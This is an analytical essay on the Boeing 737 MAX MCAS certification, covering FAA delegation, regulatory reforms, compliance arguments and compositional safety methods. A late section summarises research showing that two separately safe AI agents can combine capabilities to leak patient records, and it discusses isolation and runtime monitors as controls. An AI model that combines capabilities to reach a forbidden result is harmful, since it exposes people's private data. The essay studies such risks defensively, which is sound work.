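The FAA, like most aviation regulators, lets some of a manufacturer's employees check designs on its behalf. Boeing's organisation for this work had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, and assigned two technical specialists to each Boeing aircraft programme.

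The FAA initially left about 40% of the MAX's certification plans for Boeing's organisation to accept, and it handed over more as the project went on. It first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, but later delegated those too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review was concerned that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently, though it did not object to delegation itself, which gives a regulator access to expertise. It also found signs that Boeing's delegates were under undue pressure, and it found that internal procedures discouraged them from speaking freely to FAA engineers.

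Boeing told the House Committee that it had informed the FAA many times that MCAS had been extended to low speeds, and that FAA staff had observed the new version in test flights. The review agreed that the FAA was not completely unaware of MCAS. But the information reached separate groups in fragments, and Boeing had not updated the certification plans to describe the extension. The FAA also received only a summary of the hazard rankings, without the assumptions behind them, and too late to influence the design.

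Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS new, partly because a military tanker already had a version of it. The reviewers did consider it new, because it used the stabilizer to change how the column felt rather than to trim the aircraft. They believed that if the FAA had known the details, it would probably have requested a formal paper on this new use, and that work on that paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators.

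This is plausible, but it's less certain that closer FAA involvement would have changed the hazard ranking. The assumptions behind the ranking came largely from the FAA's own guidance, so an FAA engineer might have accepted them too. To question them, the engineer would probably have needed either Boeing's ten-second result or a better understanding of how airline pilots behave, and the FAA had very few human-factors specialists who could have provided it.

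### What pilots and trainers were not told

On 30 March 2016, a few hours after Boeing's managers approved the stronger MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. He wrote that pilots would not notice it and that it worked only far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed to the removal. The House Committee could not establish whether anyone had told him about the redesign.

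The FAA's Flight Standardization Board decides how much training pilots need when they move to a new version of an aircraft, so it needs to know what has changed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the board did not know enough about MCAS to assess the training, and probably did not realise that information was missing. The experts who approve designs and those who evaluate training also worked separately, so neither group could easily correct the other's understanding of MCAS.

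The FAA had already worried that the many small differences between the MAX and the older 737 might together require more training than Boeing proposed. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for assessing the differences together and that the guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted Boeing's argument in January 2016, two months before the redesign.

Removing MCAS from the manual also undermined the hazard assessment. In internal documents, Boeing ranked a runaway stabilizer in a steep turn as hazardous, rather than catastrophic, on the condition that pilots were trained to recognise it and worked as a team. Pilots trained for an ordinary runaway stabilizer, but they could not learn to recognise the different pattern MCAS produced if neither their manuals nor their instructors mentioned it.

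### Reforms to delegation and disclosure

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each employee whom a manufacturer selects to act on the FAA's behalf. Except for routine tasks, the FAA also cannot delegate the safety assessment of a critical design feature until it has reviewed and validated the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour. This review directly addresses the weakness in the MCAS assessment, provided that the FAA has the specialists to do it well.

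In September 2025 the FAA again allowed Boeing to issue airworthiness certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternate weeks. These certificates confirm that each aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly, so the decision does not relax the limits on delegating design questions like MCAS. Some industry executives think the stricter regime was justified after the crashes but now risks slowing innovation, according to AeroXplorer's *FAA Moves to Accelerate Aircraft Certification With New Rule Proposal*.

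The Act also requires airliner manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems. Flight manuals must describe any system that can change an aircraft's path without a command from the pilots, and explain how to deal with its failure. Boeing could not lawfully leave a system like MCAS out of the manuals today. The FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (January 2024) proposes detailed regulations to carry out the disclosure requirements. It would require manufacturers to keep disclosing such information after their first submission, which matters because Boeing strengthened MCAS late in the project.

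### New rules on safety assessment

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) updated the agency's main requirements for assessing aircraft systems and took effect on 26 September 2024. The rule applies more consistent criteria to different systems, so a hazard is less likely to be missed because it falls between separate requirements. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had asked the FAA to make the update quickly, calling the existing guidance "geriatric". Europe had adopted many of the same changes in 2003.

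But the rule mainly limits the danger from latent failures, which nobody notices when they happen and which can cause a catastrophe when something else breaks. For example, a backup valve may have been stuck for months when the main valve fails. The bad vanes that set off MCAS were not latent, because they triggered alarms around take-off, and no second part had to break.

The rule could still help indirectly, because its accompanying guidance covers a 2014 NTSB recommendation that manufacturers identify and justify their assumptions about new technology. An engineer who followed the guidance would have to justify assuming that pilots react within four seconds.

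The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) also extended safety management system requirements to aircraft manufacturers and smaller commercial operators. Such a system is a company-wide process for finding hazards, controlling them and checking that the controls work. The Joint Authorities reviewers had suggested it as one way to give safety staff more independence from designers, but a company can adopt the process and still leave its safety staff with little power to change a design.

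### What the FAA has not yet fixed

In 2019 the NTSB asked the FAA to make all airliner manufacturers consider every alarm that might accompany a failure whenever they assume pilots will respond immediately. It also asked for tested methods of checking such assumptions, and for cockpit tools that would direct pilots to the most urgent action. The 2024 rule on safety assessments lists four older NTSB recommendations that it addresses, but none of the seven from the MAX report. The FAA could carry out some of those seven through guidance. Until it does, a manufacturer can still run a simulator test like Boeing's, and the FAA's new duty to check assumptions is the main protection against such a test.

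The clearest case of a finding that the FAA has not acted on concerns the changed-product rule. The 2020 Act told the FAA to review the rule, and it set up an advisory committee in April 2024. The committee reported that December, and the FAA asked for more detail in July 2025. The committee was still working in 2026, and its task under the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Charter* (2026) is to evaluate whether any new regulations are needed.

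The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee delivered its answers on 8 July 2026 in its *Addendum to Final Report* (2026). Two of its proposals bear directly on the MAX. Manufacturers would search repeatedly for the areas a change affects and check that they had found them all. When deciding whether a modified aircraft needs a new certificate, the FAA would compare the finished product with a reference design, which could make it harder for a series of modest changes to add up to a very different aircraft without a full review.

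The first proposal would have caught the MCAS problem only if engineers had counted the vanes as part of an affected area, even though MCAS did not alter them. The committee also simplified one of its earlier definitions because foreign regulators worried that it could lead manufacturers to classify fewer changes as significant, and so apply fewer modern standards.

The US government has proposed making certification faster and cheaper. The FAA published a proposed revision of the standards for airliners on 26 June 2026 and accepted comments until 25 August, according to AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*. The U.S. Department of Transportation describes the revision as "deregulatory and relieving". It would turn exemptions and special conditions that the FAA often grants into general rules. This need not weaken the review of unusual features, because a feature like MCAS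 would not have a frequently used condition. It could free FAA engineers to spend more time on such features, but they would still have to recognise them as unusual.

The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* lists no proposals on changed products from early July to mid-September 2026. A manufacturer that modifies an old airliner can therefore still focus its review on its changes and what they affect, as Boeing did with the MAX.

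## Was the 737 MAX really compliant, and does ISO 21448 fit it?

People often describe the 737 MAX as an aircraft that complied with the rules and was still unsafe. After the crashes, Boeing and the FAA both suggested that its certification had complied with FAA regulations. Accepting this, the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure argued that the regulatory system must be "fundamentally flawed" if a compliant aircraft type could crash twice in less than five months. The committee's Republican members rejected that conclusion.

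The staff's argument depends on what "compliant" means. It could mean that the MCAS software met its requirements, that Boeing showed compliance by methods the FAA accepts, or that the aircraft met the regulations themselves. The first two can be true without the third, just as a builder can follow the drawings exactly, calculate the loads by an approved method, and still build a balcony weaker than the law requires.

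### The software and its requirements

The engineers Daniels and Tudor wrote in 2022 that the MCAS software implemented its requirements correctly, but that those requirements led to full nose-down trim after a vane failed. Appicharla quotes and criticises this passage in *The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes* (2023). The flight data support Daniels and Tudor on the narrow point that MCAS repeated its commands as Boeing had programmed it to.

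Boeing had also set broader requirements that MCAS not have "any objectionable interaction" with the piloting of the aircraft or interfere with dive recovery. The House Committee found that MCAS violated both requirements in the two crashes. John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division, told the committee in October 2019 that when pilots did not trim against MCAS, as Boeing had assumed they would, it put the aircraft into a dive from which they could not recover.

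The software therefore met its detailed requirements while the function violated higher-level ones, much as on the Mars Polar Lander. An engineer can check on a test bench that MCAS waits five seconds before repeating a command, but only pilots can judge whether an interaction is objectionable. Boeing's pilots made that judgement in a simulator without the alarms that a faulty angle-of-attack vane would cause.

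Daniels and Tudor recommend formal methods, in which engineers write requirements in a language with a precise mathematical meaning and use software to check that they are complete and consistent. This might have helped with MCAS. Engineers could have modelled a vane that stays wrong and pilots who only partly reverse each MCAS command, and required that the stabilizer never move further than the elevators could counter. A checking tool would then have shown that a few commands were enough to violate the requirement. But the engineers would have had to think of that requirement and question the assumption, which Boeing's engineers accepted, that pilots would always retrim fully.

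Appicharla objects that this account leaves out human and organisational causes. He draws on the psychologist James Reason's idea of latent failures, poor decisions made high in an organisation that do no harm until something else goes wrong. The two explanations are compatible, because Daniels and Tudor identify the requirement that was wrong and Appicharla asks why the organisation did not correct it. He also acknowledges that the 2022 paper is mainly about a different question, whether engineers can quantify software reliability.

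One piece of MAX software clearly did not do what Boeing intended. The alert that was meant to tell pilots when the angle-of-attack vanes disagreed did not work on more than 80% of the aircraft. According to the House Committee, Boeing tested the software in July 2015 without noticing the problem, discovered it by August 2017, and decided the next month to postpone the repair until 2020. In August 2018, Boeing gave Lion Air a manual that described a working alert.

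The FAA's acting head told the committee in July 2019 that the aircraft did not need this alert to meet safety regulations. But the alert was part of the design the FAA had approved, so Boeing had to make it work on every MAX it built. It did not work on most of the aircraft Boeing delivered, so those aircraft did not match their certified design and were not compliant in this respect, regardless of MCAS.

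### The accepted methods

FAA regulations mostly state a required result, such as that an aircraft must remain controllable after a failure, and the manufacturer has to show that it has achieved it. The FAA (2022) has published a compliance matrix for the MAX's stabilizer trim system, a table that sets out how Boeing was to show compliance with each rule. The evidence could include analysis, design features, tests and flight demonstrations.

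Boeing's best defence is that FAA guidance was the source of its assumptions that pilots would respond within four seconds and would use trim to relieve heavy control forces. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, relied on the process as a whole, telling House staff that by defining, delivering and certifying the aircraft, Boeing had determined that it was safe.

However, Boeing did not follow the accepted methods in every respect. The NTSB pointed out that under 14 CFR 25.1309(d)(4), a manufacturer must consider in its analysis the warnings the crew receives, the action they must take and their ability to detect the fault. Boeing did not evaluate the combined effect of the warnings. It also had no documented safety analysis of the low-speed version of MCAS, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review thought Boeing had misused a probability meant for planning flight tests.

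The Joint Authorities reviewers found the MCAS documents so fragmented that it was difficult to tell whether Boeing had fully demonstrated compliance. They did not say the aircraft had broken a rule. But Boeing had to demonstrate compliance, and its demonstration was inadequate if a panel of experts could not tell whether it had succeeded.

### The regulations themselves

The most detailed argument that the MAX broke the rules is in *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, which the Senate Commerce Committee published. Part 25 contains the US safety standards for airliners. The committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report and Appendices* lists Joe Jacobsen as the document's author and 3 September 2021 as its date.

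Jacobsen worked at Boeing for 11 years and then in aircraft certification at the FAA until 2021, specialising in performance and handling for his last 15 years there. In his 2024 testimony to the Senate, he said he had since volunteered as a safety advocate, mostly supporting families of the Ethiopian crash victims. He is well qualified to judge the design, but he is not neutral.

When the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, it listed seven safety issues. Jacobsen matches six of them to regulations. He applies these three rules to MCAS itself.

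| Rule | What it requires | Jacobsen's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 25.671(c)(1) | After any single failure in the flight controls, pilots can keep flying and land without exceptional skill or strength. Probable malfunctions have only minor effects. | One bad vane made the aircraft unsafe, and most engineers would call such a failure probable |
| 25.672(c) | After any single failure of an automatic system that the aircraft needs in order to meet the handling rules, pilots can still control it safely | A single failure led MCAS to make the flight unsafe, and the flight manual did not adequately describe this |
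| 25.1309(b) | Failures that would prevent safe flight and landing are extremely improbable. Failures that make it harder for the crew to cope are improbable. | A bad vane is a probable failure, and it left crews unable to cope |

Section 25.672 applies when an aircraft needs an automatic system to meet the handling standards. Boeing told Southwest Airlines in 2014 that the MAX needed MCAS to comply with certification requirements, so MCAS had to satisfy 25.672 as well.

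Jacobsen's claim about the vanes is well supported. Catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable", which means no more than once in a billion hours, and objects hit vanes far too often for a single bad vane to qualify.

It is harder to judge how serious the failure was, because all three rules depend partly on what pilots can manage. Boeing's own certification unit assumed that pilots would trim against MCAS within seconds, and found it compliant. If that assumption had been true, a bad vane would have been a nuisance, which the rules allow to happen fairly often. Jacobsen believes the crews could not reasonably have been expected to handle the failure.

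The evidence favours Jacobsen. Of the three crews that faced the failure, only the one with a third pilot landed safely. The NTSB thought the Ethiopian crew could also have recovered, but a possible recovery is not enough if diagnosing the problem amid misleading alarms takes exceptional skill.

A defender of Boeing could also object to the citation of 25.672(c), because the rule concerns failures of the automatic system and the MCAS software did not fail. Whether the 737 MAX violated the rule then depends on whether the vane counts as part of MCAS. This objection does not work against 25.1309(b), which requires engineers to consider systems "separately and in relation to other systems". That makes 25.1309(b) the strongest of Jacobsen's three citations.

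Some of his other citations are weaker. He lists the rule on crew alerts, 25.1322, among those the MAX violated, but Boeing had obtained an exception from the newer version, so failing to meet it was not a violation. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), FAA engineer Mike Dostert says he believes that meeting the newer standards for cockpit alerts and controls would have prevented both crashes, and he blames the changed-product rule for letting Boeing avoid those standards. This exception supports the House staff's position better than MCAS does, because Boeing complied with the law and the rule itself may have been too weak.

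The FAA's certificate does not prove that the 737 MAX was compliant either. US law requires the FAA to find that a design meets the standards before certifying it, but the FAA can be wrong. The Senate Commerce Committee describes a Boeing 707 that the FAA certified even though its design did not meet the applicable standards. The failure to comply led to an accident that killed 124 of the 135 people on board, and in 1984 the US Supreme Court held that the FAA was not liable for issuing the certificate.

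The committee also cites the Boeing 787, whose lithium-ion batteries had to be designed so that they could not overheat uncontrollably. The FAA certified the aircraft, and then two batteries failed. Those incidents were direct evidence of non-compliance because the FAA's requirement allowed no uncontrolled overheating. The rules that Jacobsen cites for MCAS allow sufficiently rare failures, so a crash alone would not show that Boeing had broken them. Showing that would also require evidence about how often vanes fail and what pilots can do.

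### What Boeing told the FAA

In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. It alleged that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS, according to the Fifth Circuit appeals court's ruling in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). Boeing admitted responsibility for the employees' acts in an agreement that postponed prosecution. The deception concerned the FAA group that evaluated pilot training, not the engineers who approved the design. In 2022 a jury acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737 of related fraud charges.

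According to the Justice Department's page on the case, Boeing pleaded not guilty at an arraignment in January 2023. In May 2024 the department told the court that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate anti-fraud programme. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected a later plea deal. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute and asked him to dismiss the charge.

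Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. O'Connor disagreed that the deal served the public interest but said precedent did not let him block it for that reason. He dismissed the case on 6 November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the families, and safety and quality measures.

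The families appealed. On 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights and that it had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. The families asked the full court to reconsider (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). The court refused, Curley (2026) reported on 26 May in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*. The charge against Boeing has never gone to trial.

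Boeing's admission that its employees misled the people who decided on pilot training still matters to the dispute over compliance. A regulator judges the evidence it receives, so if the applicant has misled it, its approval is weak evidence about the real product. The deception also weakened an assumption on which the design depended, because Boeing's hazard ranking relied on trained pilots.

The district court held that the department had been wrong and that the people killed were victims of the deception, which under the law means that the crime directly and proximately harmed them. The Fifth Circuit attributed the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS. This explanation is much narrower than the one accident investigators gave, because it leaves out the vane and the design.

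None of this proves that the aircraft broke a design rule. If the FAA had known everything, it might have approved the same MCAS and required more training. But the withheld information weakens the House staff's inference, because they treated the approval as a fair test of the regulations when some of the people applying them were misinformed about the aircraft. The staff could reply that a system that relies so heavily on a manufacturer's honesty is itself flawed, which is a better argument than pointing to the aircraft's compliance.

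### Is MCAS a SOTIF case?

ISO 21448 is a standard for road vehicles and never applied to the MAX, but its definitions can help separate the two kinds of hazard involved in the MCAS crashes. It covers hazards from functional insufficiencies, meaning gaps in a specification or limits in performance, while ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions.

| What went wrong | Where it belongs | Why |
|---|---|---|
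| The left vane gave a false reading | Fault analysis | The vane no longer measured the angle correctly |
| MCAS relied on one vane | Both | Engineers should protect against a sensor fault, and the specification lacked a comparison with the other vane |
| MCAS repeated its command, and the movements added up | ISO 21448 | Boeing had specified this behaviour |
| MCAS could move the stabilizer further than the elevators could counter | ISO 21448 | The limits on movement were part of the intended function |
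| Pilots did not respond as Boeing expected | Both | Whether people can control a hazard matters whatever its cause |
| The alert for disagreeing vanes did not work | Fault analysis | The software did not provide an alert that was in the approved design |

The main reason not to call MCAS a pure SOTIF case is that it acted on false readings from an angle-of-attack vane. Investigators attributed those readings to miscalibration, an electrical defect or an impact, all of which are faults. A triggering condition is a circumstance of use, such as low sun shining into a working camera. In the Tempe crash, by contrast, the hazard came from how Uber had designed its software to interpret the pedestrian's movements.

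The boundary is less clear if the false reading has a different cause. If ice held a working vane in one position, an engineer could reasonably treat the ice as a triggering condition, because the sensor itself would not be faulty. MCAS would still receive the same kind of number and push the nose down in the same way, which would be no safer.

ISO 21448 covers whether an emergency brake's limit on braking force is low enough, which also supports treating part of MCAS as a SOTIF problem. MCAS had a limit of 2.5 degrees for each command but no suitable limit on the total. Each command stayed within its specified limit, so the weakness was in the specification.

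Still, engineers could have found the danger without ISO 21448 or a similar standard. An ordinary fault analysis should include the case Boeing skipped, in which one angle-of-attack vane gives a wrong reading and the other works. With realistic assumptions about alarms and pilot responses, that analysis would probably have shown that the failure could be catastrophic. Because Boeing left out an important part of the analysis, the crashes are weak evidence that traditional fault analysis cannot handle complex automation.

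Examining the intended behaviour would have added protection against causes nobody had thought of. An engineer doesn't need to know what might make MCAS overpower the elevators to ask whether it should ever be able to. Boeing's repairs reflect both approaches. Comparing the vanes guards against a fault in one of them, while limiting how far MCAS can move the stabiliser helps whatever the cause.

### If the rules were adequate but misapplied

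Regulators need better rules if a compliant design was unsafe. But if the design broke adequate rules and nobody noticed, better rules may do little good, because engineers can misapply those too. Regulators would then do more by testing the manufacturer's assumptions, making sure someone examines the whole function, and finding out what the manufacturer has not told them.

For MCAS, the evidence suggests that the main problem was poor application of adequate regulations. 25.1309(b) was strict enough to rule out a design in which one bad vane could bring down the aircraft. The FAA's guidance was worse than its regulations because it encouraged engineers to assume that pilots would react quickly. Boeing applied that guidance to a situation with many more distractions, and the FAA lacked the information to challenge the result.

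The House staff were still right that some rules needed to change. Boeing could lawfully keep older cockpit alerts, and the changed-product rule did not require it to re-examine the vanes. But under the existing rules, a catastrophic ranking would have been enough to require Boeing to fix MCAS before certification.

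## When do separately verified properties add up to a safe system?

Boeing considered a false MCAS command manageable because it expected pilots to correct it. The safety of MCAS therefore depended on how pilots would behave. Engineers can write down such dependencies between parts of a system as assume-guarantee contracts, then check whether the contracts together support a claim about the whole system.

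### Assumptions and guarantees

An assume-guarantee contract states that a component will behave in a certain way (its guarantee) if its surroundings meet certain conditions (its assumptions). For example, a phone charger's contract might guarantee an output of 5 volts as long as the wall socket supplies between 100 and 240. If the socket supplies 400 volts, the charger can catch fire without violating its contract.

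Suppose engineers have verified the contract of every component and want to conclude that some claim S is true of the system. They need three things:

1. Every assumption is met, either by another component's guarantee or by a fact about the world, such as the voltage of the local grid.
2. The argument is not viciously circular.
3. The guarantees together imply S.

A circular argument can look sound without being so. Two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road might each promise to keep to their own side as long as the other does. If both are driving down the middle, they can crash without either breaking the promise. The promises do work if both drivers start on their own sides and each agrees not to leave unless the other has already left theirs, because then neither can be the first to stray.

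The guarantees can also fail to imply S even when every contract holds. A phone can overheat even if its charger supplies the right voltage and its battery lasts all day.

### Three contracts for the 737 MAX

Boeing's assumptions about MCAS can be written as contracts like these, although Boeing did not write them that way. *A Promise Theoretic Account of the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm Affair* (2020) similarly analyses MCAS as promises between parts. For MCAS, S is the claim that it never leaves the pilots unable to hold the nose up.

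| Part | Assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Vane | It is undamaged, correctly calibrated and free to move | It reports roughly the true angle of attack |
| MCAS | The reported angle is roughly right, and the pilots have fully rebalanced the aircraft before each new command | It pushes the nose down only when the angle is high, and by no more than 2.5 degrees from balance |
| Pilots | The unwanted movement is easy to recognise, and no other problem distracts them | They counter the movement within seconds and rebalance the aircraft fully |

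Nothing ensured that the assumptions about the vane would hold. Birds hit vanes, and a workshop had miscalibrated the one on the Lion Air aircraft. Once a vane gave a false reading, S depended entirely on the pilots.

The assumptions about the pilots did not hold either. *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards* (Rose, 2024) reports that Boeing documented its assumption that pilots would treat a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabilizer, but not its assumption that a false MCAS activation would always look continuous. The first assumption failed because the bad vane set off alarms. The second was wrong because MCAS, working as specified, paused between commands.

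The assumptions were also circular, since MCAS depended on the pilots to rebalance the aircraft and the pilots depended on MCAS to behave recognisably. Like the drivers' promises, this could work if the aircraft started in balance and the pilots fully reversed every command, because each new command would then begin from balance. But after one partial correction the MCAS guarantee no longer applied, and the software had no other limit on the total movement. Boeing's repair removed the circularity by making MCAS stop while the pilots could still control the nose with the column, whatever they had done before.

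Rose suggests that the undocumented assumption survived because engineers doing a traditional safety assessment list the assumptions they have some doubt about, so they don't list ones they have never noticed. Writing contracts helps because engineers must ask what each guarantee depends on, including the guarantees they feel sure of, but they can still leave out an assumption.

### Two hundred properties

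Evidence from tests always leaves some doubt, and the doubts accumulate. Suppose an assessor checks 200 independent properties and is 99.9% confident of each. If we treat that confidence as the probability that the property holds, the probability that all 200 hold is

0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.819.

There is therefore about an 18% chance that at least one fails.

Even if the properties are not independent, the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing, here 200 × 0.1% = 20%. If the properties always failed together, the chance would be 0.1%.

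The assessor can offset this accumulation of doubt by requiring more confidence in each property. At 99.9995% confidence in each, the separate doubts add up to only 0.1%. If the evidence comes from failure-free testing, the Poisson formula that ISO used for road tests gives a required test time of −ln(α)/λ, where α is the remaining doubt and λ is the failure rate to be ruled out. Raising the confidence from 99.9% to 99.9995% therefore increases the test time from 6.9/λ to 12.2/λ, which is less than double.

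Extra testing of this kind does not help if the 200 properties omit something S requires, or if engineers multiply the probabilities of events that share a cause.

### When one cause has two effects

A bad vane both triggered MCAS and set off the alarms that made it harder for pilots to respond. The correct calculation is therefore

P(crash) = P(bad vane) × P(pilots fail to cope, given a bad vane).

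An analyst who tests pilots in a quiet cockpit measures a different probability from the second term, and a much smaller one. The numbers below are invented to show how much this can matter.

| | Using the quiet-cockpit test | With the alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A vane gives a false high reading | Once in 100,000 flight hours | Once in 100,000 flight hours |
| Pilots fail to cope | 1 time in 10,000 | 1 time in 10 |
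| Resulting crashes | Once in 1 billion flight hours | Once in 1 million flight hours |

The quiet-cockpit estimate just meets the customary limit for a catastrophic failure, but the true rate is a thousand times higher. A fleet of 400 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would have a crash about every ten months on average, while the analyst would have predicted more than 800 years between crashes.

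Testing more vanes, or more pilots in quiet cockpits, would only make the analyst more certain of the wrong answer.

Under industry guidance that Rose quotes, engineers should already check that an operational event is independent of a failure before combining the two. But a connection can be hard to see when the analysis is split across separate fault trees, which are diagrams of how failures combine to cause an accident. One extract that Rose shows gives a probability below one in a billion for input failures that make a flight computer produce an undetected false MCAS signal. An extract from a different tree lists a wrong reading from the left vane as a cause of misleading airspeed and altitude. An engineer looking at either extract alone would not see that one vane could produce both effects at once.

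### Two safe agents and a forbidden result

Separately checked parts can be unsafe together even when every part works perfectly and there is no uncertainty. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves this for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with tools. Spera represents each agent as a set of capabilities, with rules for how capabilities combine to produce new ones.

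Suppose a hospital has one agent that can read patient records (*r*) but cannot send anything out, and another that can email anyone (*s*) but cannot read the records. The hospital forbids the ability to send records to outsiders (*f*). The only rule is that *r* and *s* together produce *f*.

The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything an agent can reach from that set by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure does not contain *f*.

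- cl({*r*}) = {*r*}, because the rule also needs *s*. The reading agent is safe.
- cl({*s*}) = {*s*}, because the rule also needs *r*. The emailing agent is safe.
- cl({*r*, *s*}) = {*r*, *s*, *f*}. The two agents together are unsafe.

This proves Spera's theorem, which states that combining two safe sets can produce an unsafe one.

The proof needs a rule with at least two inputs. If every rule had only one, the chain of rules leading to *f* would start from a single capability. An agent with that capability could reach *f* alone, so it would already have been unsafe.

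Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied for decades how harmless permissions can combine into harmful ones. The theorem shows that nobody can guarantee a combination is safe by checking only what each agent can do alone, but it does not show that most combinations are dangerous. The model also cannot represent safeguards that block an action, because in it adding a capability never takes another away. For example, it leaves out a person who reviews every outgoing email, even though that person might make the hospital's two agents safe together.

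If the hospital knows all the rules, it can quickly compute the closure of any proposed combination. It can also quickly check whether a combination is minimally unsafe, meaning that it is unsafe but becomes safe if any one capability is removed. To do so, it computes the closure of the whole set, then recomputes it with one capability removed at a time. Spera claims that this check is computationally hard (coNP-complete), which cannot be right unless P = NP, and most computer scientists doubt that. The main theorem does not depend on this claim. Listing every minimally unsafe combination can be impractical, however. If a forbidden result needs 20 ingredients and each has two possible sources, there are more than a million such combinations.

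Knowing all the rules is harder in practice. The hospital's check is useless if nobody has realised that reading and emailing can together cause a leak.

Spera also examined 900 records of AI agents using tools, taken from two public benchmarks. In 42.6% of them (47.4% in ToolBench G3 and 36.5% in TaskBench DAG), at least one step needed several earlier results together. For example, a travel agent might need the customer's profile, flight options and hotel options before it can find the best price. The theorem's central condition, that some rules need several inputs, is therefore often met in these benchmarks.

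The 42.6% figure counts tasks with combined steps whether or not the combined result was forbidden. It includes harmless tasks, such as comparing flight and hotel prices, so it is not the share of tasks that were unsafe. The figure is also somewhat uncertain because Spera used an automated rule to identify the combined steps in ToolBench. Two people who labelled a sample by hand mostly agreed with each other, but their agreement does not measure how often the rule was right. Spera planned to repeat the work on two other collections that have independent labels.

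### Where composition works

Isolation is the simplest way to make separate checks sufficient. If the hospital's reading agent cannot pass anything to its emailing agent, nobody can combine the two capabilities. The hospital must then verify that the agents are isolated, including from indirect routes such as a shared folder. Verifying this may be much easier than examining every task the agents could perform together.

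Engineers can also check contracts while a system is running. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for cars, drones and robots that use large AI models. When one of its assumptions fails, a component would report that its answer is unknown or unreliable, so that other components don't treat it as fact. If a monitor detected unsafe behaviour, it would switch to a simpler controller that engineers had already verified.

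The repaired MCAS works in a similar way, since it switches off when the two vanes disagree by too much. But a car at speed on a motorway cannot switch off its steering, so it needs a fallback that can keep driving or stop safely.

Zheng and colleagues set out a research agenda and caution that writing a contract for an AI component does not guarantee that the component will satisfy it. There is more practical experience with conventional control software. In *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System*, Brat, Bushnell and colleagues (2015) applied formal verification to a realistic airliner control system for NASA. They divided the problem by architecture and component, which allowed their tools to handle a system of that size. The work took several person-months, including time spent consulting experts to remove ambiguities from the requirements.

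A company can also certify a part before it knows which system the part will go into. It does this with a component safety case, which sets conditions for whoever builds the part into a larger system. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, describe a component that reports whether a worker is in a certain area. Its supplier guarantees correct reports if the incoming data is free of certain errors. The manufacturer of the whole machine must then find another component that guarantees such data.

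Some conditions cannot be met by any component. If the detector uses an infrared camera, the worker's body heat must be detectable through their clothes. Adler and Klaes would turn this assumption into a restriction on use, such as a rule about what workers may wear, so that the factory knows what to enforce. Boeing, by contrast, relied on trained pilots but removed MCAS from their manual.

A supplier can also disclose a component's weakness in its safety case. Adler and Klaes write that AI models for common classification tasks generally misclassify between one case in 10 and one in 1,000. The strictest level in traditional safety standards allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands. A supplier could still sell such a classifier by guaranteeing only modest reliability, as long as the rest of the machine provided the remaining risk reduction.

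### Working back from losses

All these methods depend on people finding the right assumptions and requirements. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of Leveson's work, is designed to help them do so. As *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains, it treats accidents as problems of control rather than problems of failure. Applied to MCAS, it would go roughly as follows:

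1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. One loss is the death of people on board. One hazardous state is a stabilizer so far nose-down that the pilots cannot hold the nose up.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, which commands each controller can give, and what feedback it receives. MCAS and the pilots both command the stabilizer. MCAS gets feedback from a vane, and the pilots get it from their instruments and the feel of the column.
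3. They take each command and look for circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
4. They work out how each unsafe command could come about, with or without a failure, and write requirements to prevent it.

STPA considers four ways a command can be unsafe. The table applies them to the nose-down command from MCAS.

| Type of unsafe command | Example | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | MCAS does nothing in a steep turn at a high angle, and the column feels too light | MCAS acts when the true angle is high |
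| Given when it is unsafe | MCAS pushes the nose down although the angle is normal | MCAS does not act on one vane's reading alone |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | MCAS repeats its command before the pilots have rebalanced the aircraft | MCAS does not act again until the measured angle has returned to a low value |
| Applied for too long or stopped too soon | MCAS keeps moving the stabilizer after the elevators can no longer counter it | MCAS stops while the pilots can still control the nose with the column |

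The last three requirements match repairs Boeing made after the crashes. This table is much easier to fill in with hindsight.

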